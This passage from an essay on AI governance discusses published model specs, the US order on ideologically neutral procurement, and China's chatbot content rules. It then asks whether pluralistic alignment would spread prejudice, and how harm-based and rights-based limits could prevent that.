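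Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare them with what models do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as evolving in response to public feedback, and Anthropic also expects to revise its own document. Each company still decides which criticism to accept. Rules that call for neutrality also don't guarantee neutral answers. Stray and colleagues found that default replies from four of five developers' models pleased liberals more than conservatives.

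The US government has used its spending to influence these rules. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality.

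There is a good case that a government that serves everyone shouldn't buy partisan software. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, so it takes a side on a disputed norm. According to Stray and colleagues, the companies' own tests are also opaque, and there is still no agreed definition of neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it for all its customers.

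China regulates much more directly what public chatbots may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. They also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service being tested should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system.

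Supporters can argue that public rules are better than leaving such decisions to companies, and people in many countries would support the ban on discrimination. But the same rules protect the government from criticism, and the people they silence have no ordinary way to vote that government out. This arrangement gives central rule-writers more lasting influence than the others described here, because every public service in the country has to follow the same rules. The effect could also compound, since Waight and colleagues found that state-scripted text already makes models more favourable to China's leaders.

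### Does pluralism license prejudice?

Suppose that one person in ten believes that daughters, but not sons, must take in their parents. A distributional model would give this advice to one user in ten. A steerable model would give it on request, and an Overton model might list it beside the other views because so many people hold it. The objection to pluralism is that it would then spread prejudice in the name of respecting differences. This objection is especially strong for models because they already associate women with care work.

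The usual reply is to set limits before applying any form of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this, adding that restrictions such as safety may rule out answers that would otherwise count as reasonable. Developers could base the limits on harm or on rights. A harm limit would exclude advice to leave the mother without care. A rights limit would also exclude telling a woman that she owes more than her brother does, or telling a family to move a competent woman into a home against her will, even if nobody could show harm.

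These limits don't have to stop a model from discussing a view. It can explain to a daughter why her relatives expect more of her than of her brother, and how they would defend this, without telling her that they are right. She may need that explanation to argue with them, and a historian or novelist may need a similar one for their work.

People also disagree about rights and harm, which is a harder problem. Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to rights, so a limit that settled the question would impose one side's answer. Developers can reduce the problem by reserving firm limits for clear cases, such as equal treatment of men and women, and leaving disputes like abortion to pluralistic answers.

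Pluralist approaches to alignment can't set every limit by vote. A vote in 1800, for example, would probably have placed few limits on slavery. Rights protect a minority only if they hold even when the majority would vote them away. But someone has to write those rights down, and whoever does gains the lasting influence that pluralism was meant to spread more widely. This is a strong reason to keep the list of rights short, publish the argument for each one, and give the people affected a way to challenge it.
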